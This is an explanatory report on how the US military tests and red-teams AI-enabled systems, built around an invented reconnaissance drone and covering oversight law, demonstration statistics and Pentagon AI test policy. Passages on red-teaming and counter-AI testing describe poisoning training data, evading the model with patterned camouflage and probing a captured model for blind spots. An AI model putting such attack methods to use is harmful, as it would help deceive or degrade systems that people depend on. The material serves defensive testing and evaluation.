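# Testing and Red-Teaming Military AI Before and After It Is Fielded

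## Who tests military AI and what the tests are for

Militaries test and evaluate equipment to find out whether it will do its job in war before lives depend on it. Testers collect data on a system under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. The United States Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon, or the Department of War by the present administration) has tested and evaluated aircraft, missiles and armoured vehicles for decades. It now has to do the same for AI-enabled systems. An AI-enabled system is a complete system, including its sensors, software, operators and procedures, in which at least one component is an AI model.

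In an invented example that this report will return to, an army buys a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone with a camera and an onboard computer. The computer runs a model, trained on labelled aerial photographs, that draws a box around anything it classifies as a military vehicle and attaches a confidence score. The drone sends the marked pictures by radio to an analyst on the ground, who accepts or rejects each mark and reports the accepted ones to a commander. The army intends to fly the drone by day over farmland and small towns, against an enemy who hides vehicles under nets, sets out decoys and jams radios. These are the drone's operating conditions, meaning the stated range of missions, environments, inputs and threats over which a claim about the system has to hold.

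### Developmental, operational and live fire testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check whether it meets its specification. For the drone, engineers might run the model on photographs it has never processed, then fly the aircraft over a range with parked trucks and count the boxes the model draws correctly. A drone that passes meets its specification, but the specification may not describe what soldiers need.

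Operational testing addresses that second question. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of the statute that includes the December 2025 amendments, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. In an operational test of the drone, ordinary soldiers who have taken the ordinary course fly it, and other soldiers try to hide from it. The main test is the initial operational test, which for a major weapon comes before full production. Follow-on tests come later, when the system, its mission or the threat has changed. In its rapid acquisition programs, the department also uses the name "operational demonstration" for a planned test event, which is not a staged show.

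Live fire testing checks whether a system survives attack and whether weapons have their intended effect. Congress wrote the requirement in 1986 with guns and armour in mind. Section 4172 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which covers the armed forces, describes firing munitions at a system loaded for combat, with the main emphasis on casualties among its users. A small uncrewed drone falls outside that section unless the Secretary of Defense designates it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), its general policy on operational and live fire testing, also covers cyberattack, electronic attack and threats that themselves use AI. For an AI-enabled system, live fire testing therefore extends to attacks on its data and its model.

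### The four qualities that testers judge

The same Department of Defense instruction has definitions for the qualities that operational and live fire tests must assess.

**Operational effectiveness** is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, including when an enemy interferes. The drone is effective if the company flying it finds hidden vehicles soon enough for the commander to act. A high score for the model on photographs isn't enough to show this.

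**Operational suitability** is how well soldiers can deploy the system and keep it working in the field. It includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and screen design. A drone that needs a software engineer beside it every morning is unsuitable, even if it takes sharp pictures.

**Survivability** is how well the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. If the enemy jams its radio, does the drone store its marked pictures and send them later, or lose them?

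**Lethality** is the degree to which a weapon can destroy or disable its target's important functions. The assessment also covers damage to the surroundings. The drone has no lethality to assess. For a missile that a commander fires at a vehicle the analyst has confirmed, testers would assess whether the hit puts the vehicle out of action.

### Who does what

The December 2024 instruction and its companion manual on AI divide the work among several offices.

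| Who | Part in testing |
|---|---|
| Developer | Usually a contractor. Builds the system and runs its own tests on it. |
| Program manager | Answers for cost, schedule and performance. Sets up the joint test team, budgets for tests and leaves time to correct what they uncover. |
| Operational test agency | One in each military department, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Plans and runs operational tests and reports to the head of the service. |
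| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Manages the oversight list, reviews test plans and results for the programs on it, and reports independently to the Secretary and Congress. The abbreviation also stands for the office. |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees developmental testing. Approves the developmental test strategy for the top category of programs under that oversight and advises on the others. |
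| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Issues guidance and methods for testing AI and coordinates common tools with the two offices above. |

Because developmental and operational testing are separate, two offices have published guidance on testing AI systems. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). DOT&E issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live fire testing.

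DOT&E runs few tests itself. It oversees the agencies that do, but only for some of the systems the department buys. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 173 programs on the oversight list in 2025. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), covers the large staff cuts at DOT&E that year. Department policy also calls for operational testing of systems that aren't on the list, but the service's own test agency usually proceeds with those without DOT&E's approval. A small drone program could easily be off the list.

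### Why Congress separated testers from buyers

A program manager who must deliver on time and within budget has an incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favorably, which can distort decisions even when everyone is honest. Congress first addressed the problem in 1971, when it required the Department of Defense to report operational test results. According to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense then told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

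GAO, then the General Accounting Office, testified in 1983 that decision-makers gave test results too little weight under pressure from a program's priority, the threat, long lead times and special interests. The data sheets sent to Congress left out test results and known weaknesses. GAO supported a bill to create a director of operational testing, and Congress created the office that year. In later testimony, GAO described the office's aims as independent oversight of the services' tests, independent evaluation and objective reporting.

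Time reported that GAO had examined six weapon systems, including the Navy's Aegis defence system, and judged the new office a failure. Later complaints were about speed and cost. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), the department itself wanted to change DOT&E's practices to field weapons faster and more cheaply. The case for speed has persisted, and it is a serious one because soldiers also suffer when equipment arrives late.

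Section 139 of Title 10, which DOT&E's *Legislation* page lists among its governing laws, creates the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The President appoints a civilian to the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director may communicate directly with the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, may see all the records the work requires, and is independent of every official responsible for acquisition. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it.

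Under Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan in writing. Afterwards, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The department cannot make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches of a new weapon, until Congress has the report in exactly the form the Secretary received. The contractor's employees may not take part in the initial operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a test that consists only of simulation does not count as operational testing.

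Section 4172 imposes a similar condition for live fire testing, which the Director monitors. The Director cannot veto production. Congress must receive the operational test report before production expands, but the report need not be favourable. The department can also put a system into use earlier, in which case the report follows as soon as practicable.

In December 2025 Congress created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway", reproduced in the notes to PolicyRisk's *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, which exempts programs from the initial operational test and the usual master plan for testing. The military departments must instead run a single strategy across developmental and operational testing and ensure that the government keeps the raw data. DOT&E remains independent, and for programs it oversees it has unrestricted access to those data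 and evaluates them throughout. However, it may not insist on a particular test plan or on approving tests in advance, so it cannot hold up a test until the plan is good enough. The pathway covers programs the Secretary designates, as well as new programs for software and certain associated hardware, so it probably includes a good deal of military AI.

### Why AI strains the old practice

The older rules suit equipment that doesn't change. The manufacturer settles the design, testers try examples that match the production model, and Congress reads a report before the military places its main order. Physics helps testers predict results in conditions they haven't tried. For example, an armour plate that stops a given round at 100 metres will also stop it at 200.

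Testers have much less to reason from with a learned model than with hand-coded software. The Department of Defense manual contrasts conventional systems, whose decision logic people code by hand, with AI-enabled ones, which derive it from patterns in training data. The models are often complex, partly random in their behaviour, and dependent on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. The drone's model may miss trucks on wet ploughed soil because few of the training photographs showed wet soil, but an engineer cannot tell by inspecting the model. Someone has to fly the drone over trucks on wet ploughed soil to find out. Retraining on the same data can produce a different model, and compressing the model to fit the drone's small computer can change its behaviour.

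AI models can also change quickly. If the developer retrains the model every month and loads the new version onto every drone, by summer the report on the spring trial will describe a model no longer in use. Conventional weapons change too, which is why follow-on testing exists, but they change much more slowly. The department wants tests of AI-enabled systems to keep up with the model's development and continue after fielding, which will not be easy for an organisation used to one big trial before production.

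### The model, the system and the people using it

A claim that "the AI works" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test. In a test of the model alone, testers feed it photographs and compare the boxes it draws with the correct answers. A test of the complete system runs the model on the drone, where vibration blurs the picture and the radio drops frames. A test with users adds the analyst, the commander and time pressure. The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the other components and with the "human-machine team", meaning the people and the system working as one unit. This is because technical measures of a module or system may not track operational performance, according to a report on AI testing by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025).

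A unit may identify far fewer vehicles in time than its model marks. Suppose a drone passes over 20 enemy vehicles and 2,000 other objects that look a little like vehicles from above, such as tractors, sheds and hay bales. The model marks 18 of the vehicles (90%) and wrongly marks 60 of the other objects (3%). The analyst receives 78 marks, fewer than a quarter of them correct, and needs 39 minutes to check them at half a minute each. If the commander has to decide within 20 minutes, the analyst can check only 40 marks and, taking them in random order, will find about nine of the vehicles. The unit then identifies about 45% of the vehicles in time, even if the analyst never makes a mistake and the radio never fails.

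A unit can also perform better than the model's test results suggest. Sorting the marks by confidence score might put most of the real vehicles at the top of the queue, and the unit would then do far better with the same model. Only a test that includes the analyst would detect the improvement.

### Red-teaming, continuous testing and the assurance case

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or tools act as an adversary and look for ways to make the system fail. A red team might drape a truck in patterned cloth to stop the drone's model from marking it, or slip mislabelled pictures into the training data. An operational test also includes an enemy, but one that behaves as a real enemy would be expected to, so the results can support an estimate of how often the drone succeeds. A red team targets suspected weaknesses, so ten failures in a day of red-teaming prove that those failures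 are possible but provide very little evidence of how often they would happen in use.

Continuous testing takes place throughout development and use, and testers repeat it when the system, its data, its mission or the threat changes. The drone would need new tests if its model were retrained, or if it moved from farmland to desert with the same model.

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that the evidence supports the claims in real use. One claim might be that, by day over farmland, a trained analyst using the drone finds at least two thirds of the enemy's vehicles within 20 minutes. The evidence would be the record of the test flights. The argument has to show that those flights resemble the war the army expects, which means that the test range is enough like the farmland, the soldiers playing the enemy are enough like the enemy, and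 the model tested is the same one now on the drones. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend most of it on the argument, because flight data can look convincing even when it comes from the wrong terrain.

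## What a successful demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Suppose the maker of the reconnaissance drone invites army officers to a test range. The company's pilot flies it over a field with five parked trucks, the model draws a box around each one, and the marked pictures come up on a screen. The company does this ten times in two days and the drone never misses a truck. The officers have watched a demonstration, which is a staged event showing that a system can do something, without the sampling, independence or pass criteria of a test. They have good reason to believe that the camera, the model and the radio work together over that field, but much less reason to believe that soldiers would find hidden vehicles with the drone in a war.

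### How a demonstration differs from an operational test

An officer who has to judge a demonstration can set it beside an operational test on six points.

| | Typical demonstration | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases? | The developer or sponsor, who has an interest in cases the system can handle | Testers, who try to cover the operating conditions |
| Who runs the system? | Often company engineers or picked operators | Ordinary soldiers with the ordinary training |
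| Does an enemy act? | Rarely; targets stay where the organisers put them | Yes; soldiers playing the enemy hide, deceive and jam |
| Does anyone count the failures? | Organisers may repeat a failed run or leave it out | Testers log every run |
| Did anyone fix pass criteria beforehand? | Seldom | Yes, in the test plan |
| Is the version shown the one the military will field? | Often a prototype, sometimes tuned for the day | The production version, or one very close to it |

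Few real events match the middle column exactly. On 8 January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, launched four small drones, some packed with plastic explosive, at a column of inflatable tanks. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), one drone guided the other three to their targets, and a defence official said that a single operator had commanded three types of drone through a common communication system. The event did fairly well on the second point, since special operations forces, Marines and Air Force bomb disposal personnel took part. But inflatable tanks don't jam radios or hide, and the official gave neither a count of attempts nor a pass criterion. When asked about AI, the official did not specify whether or how the swarm had used it. The event is therefore decent evidence that one person can direct several kinds of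 drone at once, but it provides no evidence about an AI model.

The gap between the columns matters more when a purchase follows directly from the demonstration. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition between manufacturers. A competition has one advantage over a single vendor's demonstration, because someone has to score the entrants against each other. But the result is a ranking, and the best entrant may still perform poorly in the conditions the army expects.

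### What a run of successes proves

To judge how strong a record ten flights without a failure is, we can treat each flight as one run, which succeeds if the analyst finds at least two thirds of the vehicles within 20 minutes. The true success rate, *p*, is the share of all such flights in real use that would succeed. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in *n* runs is *p*ⁿ.

A drone with a true success rate of 74% would complete ten flights without a failure only about 5% of the time, and a less reliable drone would do so even less often. After ten flights without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out success rates below 74%, at a 5% risk of error. This lower 95% confidence bound is the success rate *p* at which *p*ⁿ equals 0.05, or 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of flights.

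| Runs, all successful | Lower 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The bound is a minimum, and the drone may well be more reliable than that. But showing a high minimum takes many flights. An army that wants to show a success rate of at least 95% needs 59 flights without a failure, and a drone with a true rate of 98% would manage that only about 30% of the time. If the army allows one failure, it needs 93 flights, and the same drone would pass about 44% of the time.

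The army has to choose between those two plans before it starts. Suppose it plans 59 flights, sees one failure, and then decides to carry on to 93. A drone whose true success rate is exactly 95% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to about 7.5%.

Vendors often advertise much shorter records. Swarm Aero (2026), whose software lets one operator command many uncrewed craft, announced "100% live-fire target hits (3/3)" at a US Navy experiment in Florida. By the formula, three hits out of three support a success rate of at least 37%.

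Even the 37% figure holds only if the three shots were independent runs drawn from the conditions of real use. A staged event usually breaks that assumption, and one way it can do so is through the choice of cases. Suppose that in the war the enemy leaves its vehicles in the open on 60% of flights and hides them under nets on the other 40%. The drone succeeds on 98% of flights over open vehicles and 30% of flights over netted ones, so its true rate is about 71%. If testers drew 20 flights at random from this mixture, the chance of the drone succeeding on all of them would be about 1 in 1,000. If the company showed only open vehicles, the chance would be 67%. The formula returns 86% for 20 successes in 20 flights however the flights were chosen, so it gives the wrong answer for the company's demonstration, where the drone's true rate is only 71%.

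Ten flights on one afternoon, over the same trucks in the same light, may also not be independent. In the extreme case, the ten successes provide only as much evidence as one, and the lower bound falls to 5%. For the same reason, five trucks in one photograph don't count as five runs.

Leaving failures uncounted is also misleading. A drone that fails half the time has about an even chance of succeeding three times in a row somewhere in ten flights, and anyone shown only those three flights will think it is reliable. More flights of the same kind would not fix any of these problems, which is why testers put so much work into sampling the operating conditions when they plan a test.

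### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force held three events that came closer to a test, because the organisers compared people with software on the same task. The events, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), ran for about two weeks each in April, July and September. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the series, said in remarks published by Osborn (2026) that the team wanted to find out whether AI was ready, whether industry had usable tools, and how good the AI was. These are sensible questions for an experiment, but they are looser than pass criteria, and Ohlund said afterwards that all of the hypotheses had turned out to be true.

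The July sprint, DASH 2, dealt with choosing a weapon system to destroy an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, six companies and one military team watched battle management crews work unaided, then built software to help them and revised it as they went. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork, so the vendors were not the only ones measuring. But the wing was also a partner in the experiment, and Ohlund's team oversees development of the capability, so an operational test agency would have been more independent.

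The AI was much faster than the crews. The department reported recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options than the crews produced alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, put the times at about eight seconds against the crews' 16 minutes, and the number of plans at ten against their three. The two accounts are consistent on speed but differ widely on the number of plans, and neither explains how the organisers counted them.

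The department was also more positive than Claude about the quality of the software's plans. It put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of software that matches an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. He thought two weeks had been too short to build in checks. The department also said changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The higher figure is a projection, and confirming it would require testing the changed algorithm on new problems.

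How much time the crews save depends on how they use the output. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes, about three times as long as the unaided crews took to write plans. In practice the officer would read only the top-ranked plans, so the ranking matters as much as it does for the drone's analyst. The officer's ability to notice a bad plan matters as much. The time from identifying a target to making a sound decision would be a better measure than the time the software takes to generate options.

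In September, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action in a simulated battle, with American, British and Canadian operators. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) quoted Ohlund as saying that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the plans from the best software were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable.

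This result may partly answer Claude's doubts about quality, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. If seven equally good tools had a true rate of 90%, and judges scored 50 plans from each, the top tool would score about 95% on average through luck alone. That effect is far too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but it means the 97% probably overstates what the same tool would achieve on new problems. The Air Force's account omits the number of plans and the names of the judges.

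A more serious limitation is that the simulation could not fully include weather. People added it by hand, announcing an airfield closure or a delay, a practice called white carding. In Claude's example two months earlier, cloud had made the weapon choice unsuitable. A high score in a simulation with so little weather doesn't show whether the software now allows for cloud.

Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, and took this as a sign that the systems were effective. The strength of that evidence depends on how many outputs the team checked. At 95% confidence, 20 outputs without a hallucination would be compatible with a rate of up to 14%, and 299 with a rate of up to 1%.

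### The demonstrations due in July 2026

The department also uses demonstrations to manage its most prominent AI work. In its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) named seven "pace-setting projects" and required an initial demonstration of each within six months, by 9 July, run by "transition-partner user(s)", the people due to take over the system. Having users run the event is better than leaving it to vendors. The department ordered the projects to be measured on speed of deployment, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact, but it set no minimum performance for the demonstrations.

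In August, a commentary on the national security site War on the Rocks said that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. This is too sweeping, because public information is available about some of the projects.

Swarm Forge, the drone swarm project behind the Camp Blanding event in January, has the best claim to have met the deadline. Its organisers scheduled a larger event, Crucible 2, at the same base for 22 to 26 June. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the organisers had picked 25 companies from 133 submissions and would give them contracts to continue the work, whether they demonstrated or only observed. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had asked vendors for swarms of different small drones that could operate with poor or blocked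 communications. Lockheed Martin has since said that it successfully demonstrated its swarm software at a Swarm Forge Crucible in June. The event therefore very probably took place, but a participant's claim of success, without numbers, is weak evidence of how well the swarms performed.

The Pentagon publicly launched Agent Network on 25 June. The network is to connect AI agents that analyse intelligence and recommend courses of action. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists three regional commands as partners and predictive targeting among the first uses. However, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) described testing and operational evaluation as still to come.

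GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, is well past the demonstration stage. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that it had more than 1.2 million users, and in September he said up to 2 million people used it each week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He also said more than 60,000 AI agents had been deployed through the platform, and these may cover some of the work of a separate project, Enterprise Agents. The department does not appear to have announced a demonstration by early October for any of the other three projects, which are Ender's Foundry, a simulation project, and Open Arsenal and Project Grant, both intelligence projects. It may have held some in private, because much of the work involves intelligence.

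Wide use does not by itself settle the questions that a demonstration leaves open. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, cited the American campaign against Iran, in which AI-enabled tools had helped forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets, and concluded that "the question now is not whether it works". War does involve real users, a real enemy and the fielded version, all of which a demonstration lacks. But Stanley's figures are for volume and speed, and he gave no count of wrong identifications. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven, the targeting system he was describing, date from 2024. According to War on the Rocks, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, against 84% for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then, but the number of targets struck can't establish that.

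### What demonstrations do well

The military should still hold at least as many demonstrations as it does now. A full operational test is slow and expensive, and much of the money is wasted if the radio can't carry the pictures. A day on a range will usually expose that sort of fault. AFRICOM, the American military command for Africa, tested a defensive drone swarm in stages. Its chief innovation officer said that a first demonstration had given "initial technical feasibility insights". The team then tried the system in a controlled setting, against a single drone and against several at once.

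Demonstrations also let users try a system while it is still easy to change. One DASH 3 participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to regard some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. Such a comment is very useful to a developer but would be useless as a pass criterion. In Britain, Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, gave army operators a swarm of eight drones, and by September 2026 they had experimented with it for eight weeks. The army plans to use these and later trials to help decide what it buys.

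A demonstration may be most useful when it stops a bad idea early. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a year-long contest to design a surveillance drone small enough for a backpack. No team completed the final fly-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to the Forging Board*, so the agency kept its $100,000 prize and built none of the designs. More programs could use this kind of early test. GAO found that almost half of the programs on one of the Pentagon's fast acquisition routes had started with immature technology, even though leading practice is to drop technology that would delay a first usable product.

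Demonstrations are useful only if the organisers admit failures. According to Responsible Statecraft, a software glitch caused two autonomous boats to collide in a 2025 test off California, and the department paused a contract worth nearly $20 million. The collision was embarrassing, but it was probably more useful to the buyer than a test without problems would have been.

### What to record so that the results count later

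A demonstration can also contribute to a later test, provided that someone keeps the right records on the day. Testers can rarely reconstruct them afterwards. For the drone, they would need:

- the exact version of the model, software and hardware, with any changes made during the event
- enough about the training data to check whether it included the same field or vehicles
- who chose each case and why, and the terrain, light, weather, concealment and jamming on each flight
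- every attempt in order, including rehearsals, aborted flights and restarts
- who flew the drone and checked the pictures, how much training they had, and what help company staff gave them
- what the people playing the enemy were free to do, and what they did
- the pass criterion and scoring rule, with the date on which someone wrote them down
- the raw pictures, logs and times, together with the true positions of the vehicles, in the government's hands.

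Suppose the company flies 20 times and keeps all of this. Testers may later find that ordinary soldiers flew 12 of the flights, over 12 different stretches of farmland, with the version the army is now buying. If all 12 succeeded, the lower bound is 78%. That figure holds only for the conditions those flights represent, so if every vehicle stood in the open, the army still has to test the drone against vehicles under nets. The testers also have to decide which flights qualify before they look at the results. Otherwise they could exclude a flight because the drone failed and justify it by calling the flight unsuitable.

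## What Pentagon test policy requires of AI systems

If the United States Army bought the reconnaissance drone, its testers would work mainly from DoD Instruction 5000.98 and the companion manual on AI, DoD Manual 5000.101. Both took effect on 9 December 2024. The instruction covers almost everything the department buys, from missiles to business software, and the manual adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Both apply to all programs they cover, including those that are not on DOT&E's oversight list.

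The manual is only 25 pages long, partly because it relies on others in the same series. Its live fire rules, for example, build on the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), which covers survivability and lethality testing in general. The Department of Defense instruction refers testers of AI-enabled systems to a manual numbered 5000.97, but the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has no entry with that number. The correct number is presumably 5000.101.

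### What testers have to evaluate

The Department of Defense manual requires testing to keep pace with changes to the model and continue during use. Each time the drone's developer retrains the model, the manual leaves the amount of retesting to a risk assessment based on the mission. The model probably needs less retesting if an analyst will check its marks before anyone acts on them than if a wrong mark could set off a strike.

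The requirements are firmer for the complete system than for the model. A program must test the model, but the manual lists only what those tests "may include", such as bias, instability and performance under attack. Tests of the integrated system "must include" the human-machine team, the hardware on which the model will run, and the consequences of errors. This priority is sensible because soldiers depend on the whole system. However, a program in a hurry could test the model very lightly and still comply. It might then discover during expensive range tests that the model misses trucks in the rain, a flaw that a day of testing on photographs would have revealed.

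Testers must also judge whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when its performance leaves the expected range, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. For the drone, testers could alter the model partway through a flight, without warning the analyst, so that it starts marking every hay bale, and time how long the analyst takes to notice. A delay of an hour would be a serious problem even if the model rarely failed in this way.

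The manual sets no fixed standard for how much testing is enough, so testers must define their own. Its examples are measures of how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the environment of real use. A test can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, photographs of Arctic tundra would differ greatly from the drone's training pictures but provide little evidence of how it performs over farmland.

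### What the test strategy must contain

The program manager and the testers set out their approach in a test strategy, which on larger programs is a test and evaluation master plan. Department of Defense Manual 5000.100 explains how to write one. For AI-enabled systems, Manual 5000.101 requires additional contents. The main items are below, each with an example of what it might contain for the drone.

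| Required in the strategy | Example for the drone |
|---|---|
| Data cards, on how developers collected, processed and used the data | Photographs from two summers over dry farmland, with few pictures of wet soil |
| Model cards, on the model's capabilities, limits and performance | Finds uncovered trucks by day; no results for snow |
| Model metrics, and how testers will adapt them to the mission | Recall and precision, plus the share of vehicles the unit reports within 20 minutes |
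| The process for building and maintaining test data | Who photographs new terrain, and who keeps those pictures from the developer |
| Plans for simulation, including rare and dangerous conditions | Simulated flights under heavy jamming |
| A plan for evaluating the human-machine team | How many analysts take part and how much training they have |
| Measures to evaluate again during use | Vehicles found after a change of camera or enemy tactics |
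| A monitoring plan | Who compares each month's rejected marks with the previous month's |

The strategy must also cover safety and show how the system fits the department's five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

The manual gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples of model metrics. It defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's classifications that are correct. This measure can be misleading when targets are rare. On the flight over 20 enemy vehicles and 2,000 other objects, the drone's model correctly marked 18 vehicles and wrongly marked 60 other objects. It classified 1,958 of the 2,020 objects correctly, for an accuracy of 97%. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it marked, was 90%, but its precision, the share of its marks that were correct, was 23%.

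A model that never marked anything would have been 99% accurate on the same flight. None of the three metrics shows that the unit identified only about 45% of the vehicles in time. A reviewer should therefore look first at the metrics that testers have adapted to the mission. A strategy that reports only accuracy is probably of little use, even if the accuracy is high.

The plan for each test event must also state how often developers train the model, whether they will do so during the event, and which data are synthetic. Suppose the army flies 59 times without a failure, but the developer loads a new model after the first 30 flights. The army then has evidence from only 29 flights on the new model, and the lower 95% bound on its success rate is 90% instead of 95%. Evidence on the old model may still be relevant, but someone has to argue that the two models are similar enough.

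Testers can do little of this without access to the developer's work. The manual therefore directs test organisations to help the program manager write contract terms on access to training data, trained models and training methods. It also requires the program manager to ensure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications. An army that asks for the data only after signing the contract will have a weak bargaining position.

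### Attacks on the data and the model

The Department of Defense manual's very short live fire section says that testing must include "counter-AI techniques", including data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Testers must also consider the additional openings that data, models and sensors give an attacker. An attacker poisons data by manipulating what developers use to train or check a model. Evasion is deceiving the finished model, as a truck crew might do by covering the truck with patterned cloth. Interrogation is querying the model to obtain information from it.

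An enemy who recovers a small drone that has crashed can test its model. The enemy could show the model thousands of pictures of trucks under different camouflage nets, find a net pattern that it nearly always misses, and issue nets with that pattern to every unit. The army's own testers can run the same experiment with one of their drones, preferably before the enemy does.

The glossary's definition of extraction is less helpful. Security researchers generally use the term for stealing a model, or recovering its training data, by querying it. The manual defines it as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which describes ordinary data analysis rather than an attack. A test team that followed the definition literally could report that it had tested for extraction without trying to copy the drone's model.

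It is also unclear whether the live fire rules cover the drone, since the statute covers it only if the Secretary designates it. The Department of Defense instruction is broader and applies to any system that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions" and is critical to operations. The army could argue that an unarmed camera drone does none of these things. But the instruction also requires operational tests to include the threats the system will face, such as cyberattack, jamming and threats that use AI. Testers could therefore include nets, decoys and attacks on the model in the operational test, whatever the army decides about live fire.

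### Retesting, drift and returning to an earlier version

The program manager must develop criteria that trigger new testing after fielding. The instruction calls for clear, quantifiable criteria, and its examples are the passage of time and a substantial change in the operating environment or the mission. For the drone, the criteria might be any retraining of the model, a new camera, a move to another region, or six months without a test. Another could be a rise in the share of marks that analysts reject, say from the 77% on the example flight to 85% over a week.

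None of these numbers comes from the policy, which sets no intervals or thresholds. That is reasonable, because six months might be far too long against an enemy who changes nets every few weeks and needlessly short for software that sorts invoices. But program managers have to pay for new tests and explain bad results, so they have an incentive to choose triggers that rarely go off. The test organisations help set the criteria and should probably push hardest on the choice of triggers.

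Test organisations must also enable "timely detection of data drift", a change over time in the inputs a system receives, or in its performance on them, that makes earlier test results unreliable. Test organisations must support automated alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem.

Going back to an earlier version works well if a bad update caused the fault. If the enemy has started using new camouflage nets, last month's model will probably miss the trucks too, and the unit may have to have an analyst look at every picture. The army therefore needs to know which problem it has, and it can't tell from a falling detection rate alone.

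### What the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because the procedures for testing such models were the most mature. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It also excludes "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E planned to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types had matured.

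The manual clearly covers the drone's model, which learned from labelled photographs, but excludes the commercial language models on GenAI.mil. The exclusion was defensible in 2024, because requiring a procedure that doesn't work can create false confidence. But the manual now omits the type of AI most of the department's staff are likely to use.

The excluded systems are still subject to operational testing. If the department acquires a language model to help plan strikes, Instruction 5000.98 requires testing it with typical users and against realistic threats. But testers have no binding procedure for the parts of testing that are specific to such models, including how to score an answer when several different answers would be acceptable.

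The manual is also inconsistent about what it covers. It requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, such as "hallucinations." Its glossary defines a hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, which is mainly a problem of generative AI. Perhaps the drafters had in mind systems that combine generative AI with other models. Suppose the drone's maker added a language model that turns the analyst's accepted marks into a written report. The manual would cover only the model that marks vehicles, yet it requires testers to consider the combined output of all the models in a system. The safest reading is that testers should check the reports for invented vehicles.

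DOT&E does not appear to have revised the manual. The official list, in a version whose latest entry was from 10 July 2026, still showed the manual's original date and no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* had no newer version of Instruction 5000.98 as of 8 April. The Department of War has continued to write other test policy, such as *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026) on cyber testing during development. DOT&E, which would have to update the AI manual, lost many of its staff in 2025.

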